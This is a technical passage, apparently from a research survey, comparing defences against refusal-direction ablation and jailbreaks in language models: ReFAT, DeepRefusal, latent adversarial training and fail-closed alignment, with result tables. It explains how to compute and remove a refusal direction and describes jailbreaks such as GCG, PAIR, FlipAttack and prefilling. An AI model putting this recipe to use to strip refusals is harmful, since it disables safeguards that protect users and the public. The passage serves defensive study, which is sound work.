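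The share of the variance that those two components explain would be more informative. For 1,000 samples of isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions, a standard result on random matrices implies that the largest principal component should explain about 0.22% of the variance, and the top two together less than half a percent. This estimate is not from the paper. If the two components explain 10% or 20%, the disturbance is far from isotropic.

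A second check is to average the displacements. Suppose a developer inserts a forget word into 1,000 questions and records the activation's displacement vector each time. If the displacements are zero-mean isotropic noise, they mostly cancel, and their average is about 1/32 as long as a typical one. A much longer average would mean that the word pushes activations in a consistent direction.

There are good reasons to expect the inserted word to shift the activation in a consistent direction. The test inserts the same word every time. Representation-based unlearning also trains the model to move its activations on forget-set text toward a particular target, and if one forget word is enough to trigger this, the activation should move toward that target. The backdoor explanation therefore fits badly with the noise assumption, even though both come from the same paper. A consistent shift would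 also break the symmetry between rises and falls in loss that the theorem relies on.

None of this undermines the MMLU results, which do not depend on the theorem. It does leave open why the method works.

### Zero-mean noise leaves the average gradient alone

The squared-error objective makes the puzzle sharper. Because δ has mean zero and is independent of the model in training, expanding the square gives

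$$\mathbb E_\delta\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)-\delta\big\|^2=\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2+\nu d .$$

The extra term νd does not depend on the weights θ, so at any given setting of the weights, the expected gradient is the same with noise as without it. Disturbing a model's own activations adds a curvature penalty, but here the noise is in the target, so there is no such penalty. If the developer averaged over enough draws at every step, Random Noise Augmentation would reduce to ordinary unlearning.

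This holds when the noise enters at the same layer where the loss compares the two models. Any benefit must then come from randomness in the individual updates. Before the first update the two models are identical, so the ordinary retain loss has zero gradient, but with noise in the target the first retain gradient is entirely random.

Random updates can affect which solution training reaches. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights on small random batches. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves that SGD with noise added to the training labels converges to a stationary point of a different objective, the original loss plus a penalty on sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. The penalty's strength depends on the step size, the amount of label noise and the batch size. A noisy activation target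 is a kind of noisy label, so something similar could happen in unlearning.

*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) illustrates the effect in a much simpler setting, a product of matrices fitted to data. SGD with label noise found flatter solutions with much lower test loss than SGD without it. However, the flattening is expected to begin after the training loss has reached zero, and the supporting theory takes the limit of very small steps. Dang and colleagues trained for 500 steps with Adam rather than SGD, while the forget loss pulled the model away from the reference. It is unclear how much of the theory holds under those conditions. They also wanted the model to be stable when a word changes the activations, which is not quite the same as flatness with respect to the weights.

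Adam provides a more mundane explanation. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so noisy gradients lead to smaller steps. For a weight with a steady gradient $g$ and added noise of standard deviation $s$, the average step is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2+s^2}} .$$

If the noise is three times the size of the steady part of the gradient, Adam's step shrinks to about a third. Adam receives the sum of the forget and retain gradients, so noise in the retain target would also slow down the forgetting. A model that changed less might simply have weaker accidental triggers. Dang and colleagues report that their method did not weaken unlearning, which counts against this explanation, though a model can score near chance on forbidden questions over a range of step sizes. Running ordinary unlearning with a smaller step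 size, or with equally large noise added directly to the gradient, would help test the explanation.

Some independent evidence suggests that noisy updates can help. *Downgrade to Upgrade* compared optimisers for unlearning and found that cruder ones often gave more robust results. These included optimisers that use only the sign of the gradient and zeroth-order methods, which estimate the gradient from changes in the loss. The paper's explanation is that noisier updates lead the model to regions of the loss where it is harder to disturb. Its tests disturbed the model after unlearning and did not insert forget words into ordinary questions, so they support Random Noise Augmentation only indirectly.

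### When random perturbations shift the average

The noise does not cancel if it passes through further layers before it reaches the target, because zero-mean noise at the input of a nonlinear function generally does not produce zero-mean noise at the output. Preference-based methods often compare the two models' output probabilities, so noise in the reference model's activations passes through several nonlinear steps before the comparison.

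Suppose the reference model chooses between two tokens and gives the right one a score advantage of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. If noise in the activations shifts this advantage with a standard deviation of 2, the average probability falls to about 87%. This happens even though the noise is symmetric, because a probability of 95% can fall much further than it can rise. A model trained on these targets learns to be less confident, so the noise has changed the expected gradient.

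Such a shift may contribute to the gains for preference-based methods. It cannot explain the gains where the loss function compares activations at the noisy layer, and representation-based methods recovered a larger share of what they had lost.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, measured the same kind of shift in models facing untidy prompts. They made random changes that leave a prompt's meaning alone, such as different formatting, invisible characters and typing errors. For an output $M_i$ of some part of the network, they define the perturbation-induced bias as

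$$\mathbb E_{\delta x}\big[M_i(x+\delta x)-M_i(x)\big].$$

In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, adding random noise to the activations shifted the average value of a large proportion of the 4,096 features just before the final scores, rather than only scattering them around their usual values.

They then tried to predict the shift with a linear regression on the model's features and subtract it. This required pairs of clean and altered prompts, but no retraining or correct answers. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks where the alterations noticeably reduced accuracy. With altered formatting, the correction recovered on average 93.4% of the lost accuracy for Qwen, 67.8% for Olmo and 20.1% for Llama. The Llama results varied enormously between tasks, with a standard deviation of 96.6. With altered text, the averages were between 51% and 66%.

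The correction lowered accuracy on clean prompts by 3% to 5% on average in the formatting tests, and by as much as 16.4% for Llama in the text tests. A developer who expects mostly clean prompts might reasonably prefer the uncorrected model.

The effect of the correction also depended on the layer where it was applied. In a smaller test on school-level mathematics problems, text changes lowered Qwen's accuracy by 34.3 points. Correcting the activations at layer 8 recovered 68.8% of that drop, and correcting them at layer 16 recovered 59.4%, but correcting them at layer 32 increased the drop by 79.5%.

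Zhou and colleagues argue that making a model less sensitive to its input is not enough when this bias is large, which seems too strong as a general claim. The average shift is at most the model's greatest sensitivity times the average length of the perturbation, so training that lowers sensitivity everywhere must eventually reduce the shift too. Their measurements do show that models of this size have substantial shifts to correct, and that a simple correction often works without this training.

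They were surprised that random changes did so much harm, because earlier theory had predicted that random perturbations would rarely matter. They attribute this to the theory's assumption that data spread over many dimensions, whereas the features for each of their tasks spanned only four or five principal components. Isotropic noise would barely move the activations along so few directions, so a developer who wants training noise to resemble these everyday disturbances would have to concentrate it on the directions that matter for the task.

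## Perturbations along known directions, such as the one for refusal

A developer can estimate a direction for refusal from a few hundred prompts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that removing this one direction from a chat model's activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

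### Computing and removing the direction

To estimate the direction at layer $l$, the developer records the activation $h^{(l)}(x)$ at the last token of each prompt in a harmful set and a harmless set, then subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$r^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harm}}}h^{(l)}(x)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{safe}}}h^{(l)}(x),\qquad \hat r=\frac{r^{(l)}}{\|r^{(l)}\|}.$$

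Averaging cancels most of what varies from prompt to prompt and keeps whatever differs systematically between the two sets, which may include more than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it. A jailbroken model could still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

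Every layer and token position gives its own candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues' procedure tests the candidates on other prompts, keeps the one that works best when added and when removed, and then removes that one direction at every layer and token:

$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h .$$

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that harmless prompts in Llama-3-8B are not centred near zero along $\hat r$. Setting the component to zero may therefore fail to stop a refusal, or may put the model in a state it never normally enters. To avoid this, they add the average component of harmless prompts back after ablation. Suppose harmful prompts average 5 along $\hat r$ and harmless prompts average 2. Ablation alone takes a typical harmful prompt from 5 to 0, and adding the harmless average back brings it to 2.

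### Refusal Feature Adversarial Training

Yu and colleagues turned this attack into a training method called Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT). It works as follows:

1. Every four updates, draw 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts and compute a new refusal direction for each layer.
2. With probability 0.5, remove these directions from the harmful prompts' activations, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
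3. Train the model to refuse the harmful prompts, whether or not step 2 removed anything, and to answer harmless prompts with their activations undisturbed.

With $p=0.5$ and desired reply $y$, the loss is

$$-p\,\mathbb E_{\text{harm}}\log P_\theta(y\mid x;h')-(1-p)\,\mathbb E_{\text{harm}}\log P_\theta(y\mid x;h)-\mathbb E_{\text{safe}}\log P_\theta(y\mid x;h).$$

The refusal direction is ablated only during training, and half of the training leaves it intact so that the model's ordinary refusals keep working. Recomputing the direction during training matters because the activations change as the weights do.

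It is unclear which operation Yu and colleagues use in step 2. They describe removing the component along $\hat r$ without adding back the harmless average, a step they dropped to save computation, but their formula subtracts the whole vector $r$. In the example above, removing the component takes a harmful prompt from 5 to 0, while subtracting $r$ takes it from 5 to 2, the average for harmless prompts.

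### Do jailbreaks work by suppressing the direction?

ReFAT never trains on jailbreaks, so how well it defends against them depends on whether they affect the model in a similar way to ablating the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues tested this with four attacks. GCG uses gradients to search for a suffix, often gibberish, that makes the model comply. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request until the attack succeeds, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of human-written templates.

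They applied the attacks to 400 harmful requests, kept the successful ones, and measured the average shift each attack caused in the activations. In all but the earliest layers of three models, the shifts pointed against the refusal direction far more than they would by chance. They then left the jailbreak text in place but restored the component along $\hat r$ to its average on the original harmful requests, which effectively disabled all four attacks.

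Yu and colleagues report that this large intervention, which might make a model refuse everything, barely changed scores on MMLU or on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded out of 10 (Llama-3-8B went from 7.24 to 7.07). This is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' finding that adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests. The table of scores also labels the intervention as ablation, so the scores may not come from a test of restoration.

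Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared changes along the refusal direction with random ones in a version of Gemma-2-9B with extra refusal training. FlipAttack, which scrambles the request and asks the model to decode it, succeeded 82% of the time and suppressed the activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that component reduced the success rate to 0%. Adding a random vector of the same length as a control left it at 80%, so the choice of direction mattered, at least for this attack and model.

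Yu and colleagues also argue that ablation is close to the worst possible perturbation. They separately added the refusal direction and 99 random vectors of the same length to the residual stream, then ranked them by how much they reduced the model's preference for refusing. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

Beating 99 random directions is a weak test. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random unit vectors typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the worst-case direction. If the model responds roughly linearly, any direction with a higher cosine would usually beat all 99, even if it is nearly perpendicular to the worst case. Comparing the known direction with a perturbation found by gradient search would be much more informative.

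The formulas for this test also have sign problems. The safety score is a ratio of two log probabilities that falls as refusal becomes more likely. The test also adds the refusal direction instead of subtracting it. If the test were run exactly as printed, it would show only that adding the direction promotes refusal. This may just be a notation error.

### What ReFAT achieved

The attack columns below give the percentage of attacks that succeed, averaged over three judge models; lower is better. The XSTest score is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answers. The embedding-space training method is CAT, which searches for harmful perturbations of the token embeddings.

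| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Ablation | MT-Bench | MMLU | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 | 7.24 | 65.9 | 97.2 |
| Refusal training | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 | 6.85 | 65.0 | 96.4 |
| R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 | 6.66 | 64.4 | 90.2 |
| Embedding-space | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 | 6.94 | 65.0 | 96.6 |
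| LAT | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 | 6.54 | 63.8 | 98.0 |
| ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 | 6.98 | 65.2 | 97.6 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 7.02 | 58.9 | 92.4 |
| Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 6.70 | 58.2 | 88.4 |
| R2D2 | 5.59 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 | 6.97 | 57.2 | 80.0 |
| Embedding-space | 9.71 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 57.6 | 83.6 |
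| ReFAT | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 6.94 | 58.2 | 88.4 |
| **Gemma-7B** | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 | 6.60 | 52.0 | 89.2 |
| Refusal training | 5.10 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 | 6.46 | 52.4 | 88.4 |
| Embedding-space | 4.35 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 64.4 | 6.50 | 50.9 | 87.9 |
| ReFAT | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 | 6.53 | 52.4 | 88.7 |

ReFAT's clearest advantage is against ablation, the attack it trains on. On Llama-3-8B, ablation succeeded 10.4% of the time after ReFAT, compared with 36.5% after embedding-space training and 45.0% after LAT. The ReFAT model complied with 7.6% of harmful requests without any attack, so ablation added less than three percentage points.

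The jailbreak results are more mixed. LAT did better against GCG (9.06% versus 13.3%), and ReFAT did better against PAIR (11.5% versus 20.7%). However, Yu and colleagues used a LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already released, because they lacked the resources to train one on their own data as they did the other models. The differences between LAT and ReFAT could therefore come from the data or settings as well as the kind of perturbation.

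Embedding-space training is a fairer comparison for ReFAT because it used the same prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded less often against ReFAT in 9 of 12 pairings of a jailbreak with a model, and the difference was largest for PAIR on Mistral. This is decent evidence that training against a single direction can also make a model more robust to attacks on the prompt. However, Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT's settings on 40 AdvBench requests and kept the published settings for the other methods, which may have favoured ReFAT somewhat.

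ReFAT also used much less compute. Each weight update took about 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass, compared with 1 of each for plain refusal training, 11 of each for LAT and embedding-space training, and 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes for R2D2. Yu and colleagues report a 1,700-fold saving over R2D2, which matches the ratio of forward passes. If we count both kinds of pass, the saving is about 1,000-fold over R2D2 and about 9-fold over LAT.

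Some GCG prompts still broke the ReFAT model. Yu and colleagues noticed that these often made it switch to another language, such as Italian, or to very colloquial English. The harmless prompts used to compute the refusal direction were ordinary English instructions, so the direction may not capture refusal well in other languages or styles. They suggest computing it from more varied prompts.

### Fixing the direction or recomputing it

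*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, a later method that computes one refusal direction before training and uses it at all layers throughout. The method makes one random draw for each layer and another for each token within that layer, and removes the direction only when both succeed. Each draw has probability 0.5, so any one activation loses the direction about a quarter of the time. The method also starts some training replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and trains the model to switch to a refusal.

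Xie and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-3-8B. In the table, CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task, and in a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The last column shows results for an attacker who computes a refusal direction from the trained model itself and removes it.

| Training | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefilling | Ablation |
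|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 92.5 |
| LAT | 2.0 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 91.0 |
| Harmful openings only | 50.0 | 46.7 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| Fixed direction only | 50.0 | 5.2 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Fixed direction and harmful openings | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Recomputed direction and harmful openings | 14.0 | 7.5 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| Separate direction per layer and harmful openings | 68.0 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 77.4 |

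Training against the fixed refusal direction alone stopped ablation and most of CodeAttack, but GCG still succeeded 50% of the time and prefilling 83.7%. Training on harmful openings alone also left GCG's success rate at 50%, while combining the two methods reduced it to 2%. On this evidence, suppressing the refusal direction during training does not reproduce everything a jailbreak does, and the model must also be trained to recover once it has begun to comply.

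The results for recomputed and per-layer directions raise doubts about ReFAT, which uses both. Xie and colleagues found that a recomputed direction was unstable and often failed to control refusal. But prefilling attacks also succeeded 76.2% of the time against their recomputed version, even though harmful openings alone cut this rate to 3.0%, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

The two groups' ablation attacks also differed in strength. Against Llama-3-8B without robustness training, Yu and colleagues' attack succeeded 53.3% of the time, while Xie and colleagues' succeeded 92.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues used a separate direction for each layer and added back the average activation on harmless prompts, while Xie and colleagues used the single best direction everywhere. ReFAT's 10.4% attack success rate might be higher under the stronger attack. Coalson and Hong left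 ReFAT out of their own comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

The success of ablation depended sharply on how often training removed the direction. When the probability of removal was 0.3 for each draw, ablation still succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% at a probability of 0.5 in the same series of tests. Raising the probability further mostly made the model refuse more harmless requests. Over-refusal rose from 20% without ablation to 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.

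Brugere and colleagues had objected that this kind of robustness is tied to the particular direction used in training. The evidence is mixed. On Llama-3-8B, attacks using three other ways of constructing a refusal direction succeeded against DeepRefusal between 0% and 1.3% of the time. On Llama-2-7B, an attack using the original model's direction never succeeded, but an attacker who only had to re-estimate the direction from the trained model succeeded 36.9% of the time.

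DeepRefusal training cut Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful requests translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam from 20–29% to less than 1%. This is a better result than ReFAT's failures might suggest, but the translations were fixed. The prompts that broke ReFAT came from a search aimed at the model, which is a harder test.

### What training does to the direction itself

A defence that changes how a model represents refusal can also change how easy refusal is to remove. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions they trained using Casper and colleagues' code, one with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer and the other with adversarial perturbations of the embeddings. They computed each model's own refusal direction from 100 pairs of prompts, removed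 it at every layer, and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests.

They also took the difference in activations for each harmful–harmless pair and used a singular value decomposition to measure how much of the variation lay along the strongest directions.

| Model | Still refused after ablation (%) | Variance in first component (%) | Variance in second component (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space training | 38.08 | 43.76 | 4.79 |
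| Original | 20.38 | 49.43 | 4.76 |
| Untargeted LAT | 16.92 | about 54 | about 20 |

The embedding-trained model clearly held up best. The evidence that LAT did worse than the original model is much weaker. The gap is 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points for 520 requests if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The difference could easily be due to chance, although Abbas and colleagues call LAT notably worse.

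LAT concentrated refusal in two components, which together accounted for about 74% of the variance. The refusal direction taken from the LAT model also produced the most effective attack on all three models. The LAT model resisted attacks using the original model's direction better than attacks using its own. A developer who tests only with a direction from before LAT could therefore overestimate how robust the model is.

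LAT's perturbations are optimised, not random, although Abbas and colleagues describe LAT as introducing noise, which they had expected to disperse refusal. They did not test random noise, so we cannot infer from their experiment how it would change the refusal direction.

The result also does not apply to every form of LAT. Coalson and Hong tested targeted LAT on the same base model, Llama-2, and ablation produced harmful replies only 3% to 7% of the time, depending on how they found the direction. The two experiments used different measures, prompts and versions of LAT, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of targeting.

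One possible cause of this concentration is the wording of the training data. In August 2026, Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposed that refusal is easy to ablate partly because so many training refusals start with the same words. His measure is stable rank. For a matrix $M$ with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, it is

$$\operatorname{sr}(M)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

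The stable rank is 1 if every row of the matrix points the same way, and it rises as the rows spread more evenly over different directions.

We can represent the first tokens of the refusals in the training data as a matrix with one row per refusal, where each row has a single 1 in the column for that refusal's first token. The squared singular values of this matrix are the counts of the different tokens, so its stable rank is $1/f_{\max}$, where $f_{\max}$ is the fraction of refusals that start with the most common first token. The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", and 16 if the refusals are split equally among 16 first tokens.

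These first tokens also affect the gradients. Let $w_k$ be the output vector for token $k$, which the model compares with the last-layer activation to score that token. When the training target is token $r$, the gradient at the last layer is

$$-w_r+\sum_k p_k w_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to token $k$. If every refusal begins with the same $r$, every example contributes the same $-w_r$, and the updates push the activations in a similar direction. With varied openings, the updates can spread out more. Labunets measured this on a fixed set of 80 prompts and found that the stable rank of the gradients generally rose with the number of openings, in the middle layers as well as the last.

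To test the effect of training, he fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The prompts were the same in every run, but the refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. He compared the models at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the time. Models trained on more varied openings had higher-rank refusal activations, and their refusal rates fell less when he removed one direction.

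Abbas and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The inverse of the first component's share of variance is a stable rank, about 1.9 for LAT, 2.0 for the original model and 2.3 for embedding-space training. Refusals after ablation rise in the same order. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and the two studies compute the underlying matrices differently. LAT barely changed the stable rank. Most of the extra concentration was in the second component, which has little effect on this measure.

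As a defence, varying the wording of refusals would require very little extra compute, since it needs no perturbation. But Labunets tested it in one small model and did not try removing several directions together, which is how an attacker could respond to higher-rank refusal. He also doubts that varied wording would be a complete defence.

### How many directions control refusal

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradients, not averages, to search for refusal directions. It found whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination

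$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i b_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

of $k$ perpendicular basis directions $b_i$. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and found that removing a sampled direction could suppress refusal. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones of higher dimension, according to their project page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*.

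Many directions can control refusal, even though removing one is enough to disable it. Removing one direction may interfere with the others, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the directions are perpendicular. A developer who finds several perpendicular refusal directions therefore can't assume that an attacker has to remove them all.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions are needed to control refusal reliably. They built subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and tested both adding and removing the directions. One dimension worked nearly as well as more for refusals that come from safety training, and different methods found distinct directions that worked about equally well. However, even five dimensions did not reliably control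 refusal when a model was following an instruction to refuse every request, including harmless ones.

Refusals also differ by subject. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal. Typical cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6, though several pairs were close to perpendicular. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that an attack removing one universal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

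These cosines are far above the level at which a chosen direction starts to outperform isotropic noise. In 4,096 dimensions, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.4 to the threat direction has about 650 times as much variance along that direction as isotropic noise of the same length, and one with a cosine of 0.6 has about 1,500 times as much. Training on one type of refusal direction should therefore build robustness along most of the others much more strongly than training on noise of the same length. It may have no advantage for the nearly perpendicular pairs.

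### Removing every direction found so far

A model trained to refuse without one direction can learn to rely on another, which an attacker can then remove. Coalson and Hong repeat the training to deal with this. In each of ten rounds, they search for a new direction that controls refusal, add it to the list, remove the whole list from the activations on harmful prompts, and train the model to refuse anyway. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, the ablation is

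$$h'=h-QQ^{\top}h .$$

They call the result fail-closed alignment because refusal should survive the loss of some of its parts. On harmless prompts, the training keeps the output close to the original model's.

On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the success rate on harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a control, each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could keep using the older ones. Removing all ten from that model raised the success rate to 97%. Both models had learned several directions that could induce refusal, but only training with the earlier ones removed taught the model to refuse without them.

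Coalson and Hong then compared methods using two attacks on the refusal direction. One removes the difference in means, and the other removes a direction found by gradient search. The last column gives the average success rate of six jailbreaks on five models.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, difference in means | Llama-3-8B, gradient search | Average of both attacks, four models | Average of six jailbreaks, five models |
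|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 93.0 | 75.4 | 28.4 |
| Refusal after harmful openings | 2.0 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Embedding-space | 0.0 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Targeted LAT | 51.5 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 2.1 |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0 | 37.5 | 11.8 | 3.3 |
| Fail-closed | 0.0 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Fail-closed training had the lowest averages, although its advantage over LAT on jailbreaks was within the margin of error. It also took about 2 forward and 2 backward passes per update, against 11 of each for LAT. On the fail-closed Llama-3-8B, removing the difference in means never worked, but removing a direction found by the gradient search worked 17% of the time, so an evaluation that uses only the difference in means can miss a weakness. Prefilling also remained a serious problem, succeeding 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on the same model.

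Robustness to jailbreaks was a poor guide to robustness to ablation. LAT did nearly as well as fail-closed training on jailbreaks but worst of the trained models on ablation. Its ablation results also varied widely between models. The two ablation attacks succeeded 56.5% and 37.0% of the time on Gemma-2-2B with LAT, but only 0.0% and 0.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B.

In one comparison, training a model to refuse after harmful openings, which doesn't perturb activations, protected against ablation about as well as DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction during training. Xie and colleagues had found a large difference on Llama-3-8B, where ablation succeeded 77.7% of the time after training with harmful openings and 0.2% after DeepRefusal. The two groups used different training data and settings. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is hard to say how much of the protection against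 ablation requires removing the refusal direction during training.

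## Perturbations optimised for each prompt

The methods above compute a direction and perturb the activations of many prompts along it. LAT instead searches for a separate perturbation for each prompt, so the developer doesn't need to know which direction matters. The developer does have to decide what counts as failure and where in the network perturbations are allowed.

### One training step

Suppose a batch contains harmful requests paired with refusals. One step of LAT goes like this:

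1. Run the prompts through the model up to the chosen layer, and start with a perturbation δ at or near zero.
2. Add δ, run the rest of the model, and compute the adversary's loss. Move δ a short distance down the gradient of that loss, leaving the weights alone.
3. If δ is now longer than the budget ε, shrink it back to length ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Hold δ fixed, compute the model's training loss, and update the weights.
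6. Discard δ and move on to the next batch.

Steps 2 and 3 are known as projected gradient descent. With step size η, they are

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-\eta\,\nabla_\delta\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\delta),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\delta\cdot\min\big(1,\ \epsilon/\|\delta\|_2\big).$$

If ε = 6 and a gradient step takes δ to length 8, the projection multiplies every coordinate by 0.75. The direction stays the same and the length returns to 6.

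Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of unperturbed values in the current batch, to keep the search away from activations unrelated to normal operation. They use a single range for all neurons, so the limit is loose for any neuron whose values are usually small.

Step 5 treats δ as a constant, even though the search would have found a different δ for different weights. For an untargeted attack, holding δ fixed still gives the correct gradient of the worst-case loss if the search has found the single worst perturbation, by Danskin's theorem. A search of a few steps only gets close to the worst case, so the weight update uses an approximation of that gradient.

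Most of the computation goes into the search. Yu and colleagues count 11 forward and 11 backward passes per LAT update, which is what ten search steps and one weight update would require. A small research group can still manage this. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their LAT experiments on a single GPU, and no training run took longer than 12 hours.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed both to find the attack and to train against it. The method trains a small edit to the activations instead of all the weights, and finds the attack using a reduced model that keeps only the most important neurons. So far it has results only for language models used as classifiers, so its value for chat models is still unknown.

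### What the search aims for

Let $y$ be the reply the developer wants and $\tilde y$ the one to prevent, and let $P_\delta$ be the probability that the model gives to a reply under the perturbation $\delta$. The table compares Casper and colleagues' untargeted objective with the targeted one that Sheshadri and colleagues used against jailbreaks.

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Data for each prompt | y | y and ỹ |
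| Adversary, choosing δ | maximise −log P_δ(y) | minimise −log P_δ(ỹ) − log(1 − P_δ(y)) |
| Model, choosing the weights | minimise −log P_δ(y) | minimise −log P_δ(y) − log(1 − P_δ(ỹ)) |

An untargeted adversary needs only examples of good behaviour, which suited Casper and colleagues because they wanted protection from unforeseen failures. A targeted adversary also needs examples of the bad behaviour, so the developer must have some idea of what to prevent.

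In the targeted version, the adversary minimises the model's loss with the two replies swapped. This guides the search better than maximising the model's original loss would. Let $p$ be the probability of the harmful reply. The original loss contains $-\log(1-p)$, whose gradient is $p/(1-p)$ times the gradient of $\log p$. A safety-trained model gives the harmful reply a tiny $p$, so an adversary raising this term would get almost no gradient from it. The swapped loss contains $-\log p$, whose gradient does not shrink with $p$ in this way.

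An untargeted search has a similar difficulty. Suppose the model gives the first word of its refusal a probability of 0.99, and nearly all of the remaining 0.01 to one other word. The gradient of the untargeted loss with respect to the model's output scores then has a length of about 0.014. The corresponding gradient for the loss on a nearly impossible harmful opening has a length of about 1.4, a hundred times as long.

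Rescaling the gradients to a standard length removes this difference in size, but the two gradients also point in different directions. The untargeted gradient favours the second most likely word, which may well begin another refusal. An adversary can therefore raise the loss on "I cannot help" by making the model write "Sorry", which training doesn't need to prevent because the model is still refusing.

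### Layers, tokens and ordinary data

Casper and colleagues chose one layer for each model after preliminary runs, and in transformers the best layers were early ones. They tried LAT at different depths in DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer text model, setting the budget to a fixed proportion of the activations' length so that the layers were comparable. Averaged over three runs, most early layers did fairly well and layer 3 did best. For Llama-2-7B-chat, they chose layer 4 of 32. They also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values, the vectors that attention computes from the residual stream, but perturbing the residual stream directly worked better.

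The usual motivation for LAT is that later layers hold more abstract concepts. If that explained its advantage, the best layer would probably be deeper than the third or fourth, which worked best here. The choice of layer also matters a great deal, since LAT at the wrong layer did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

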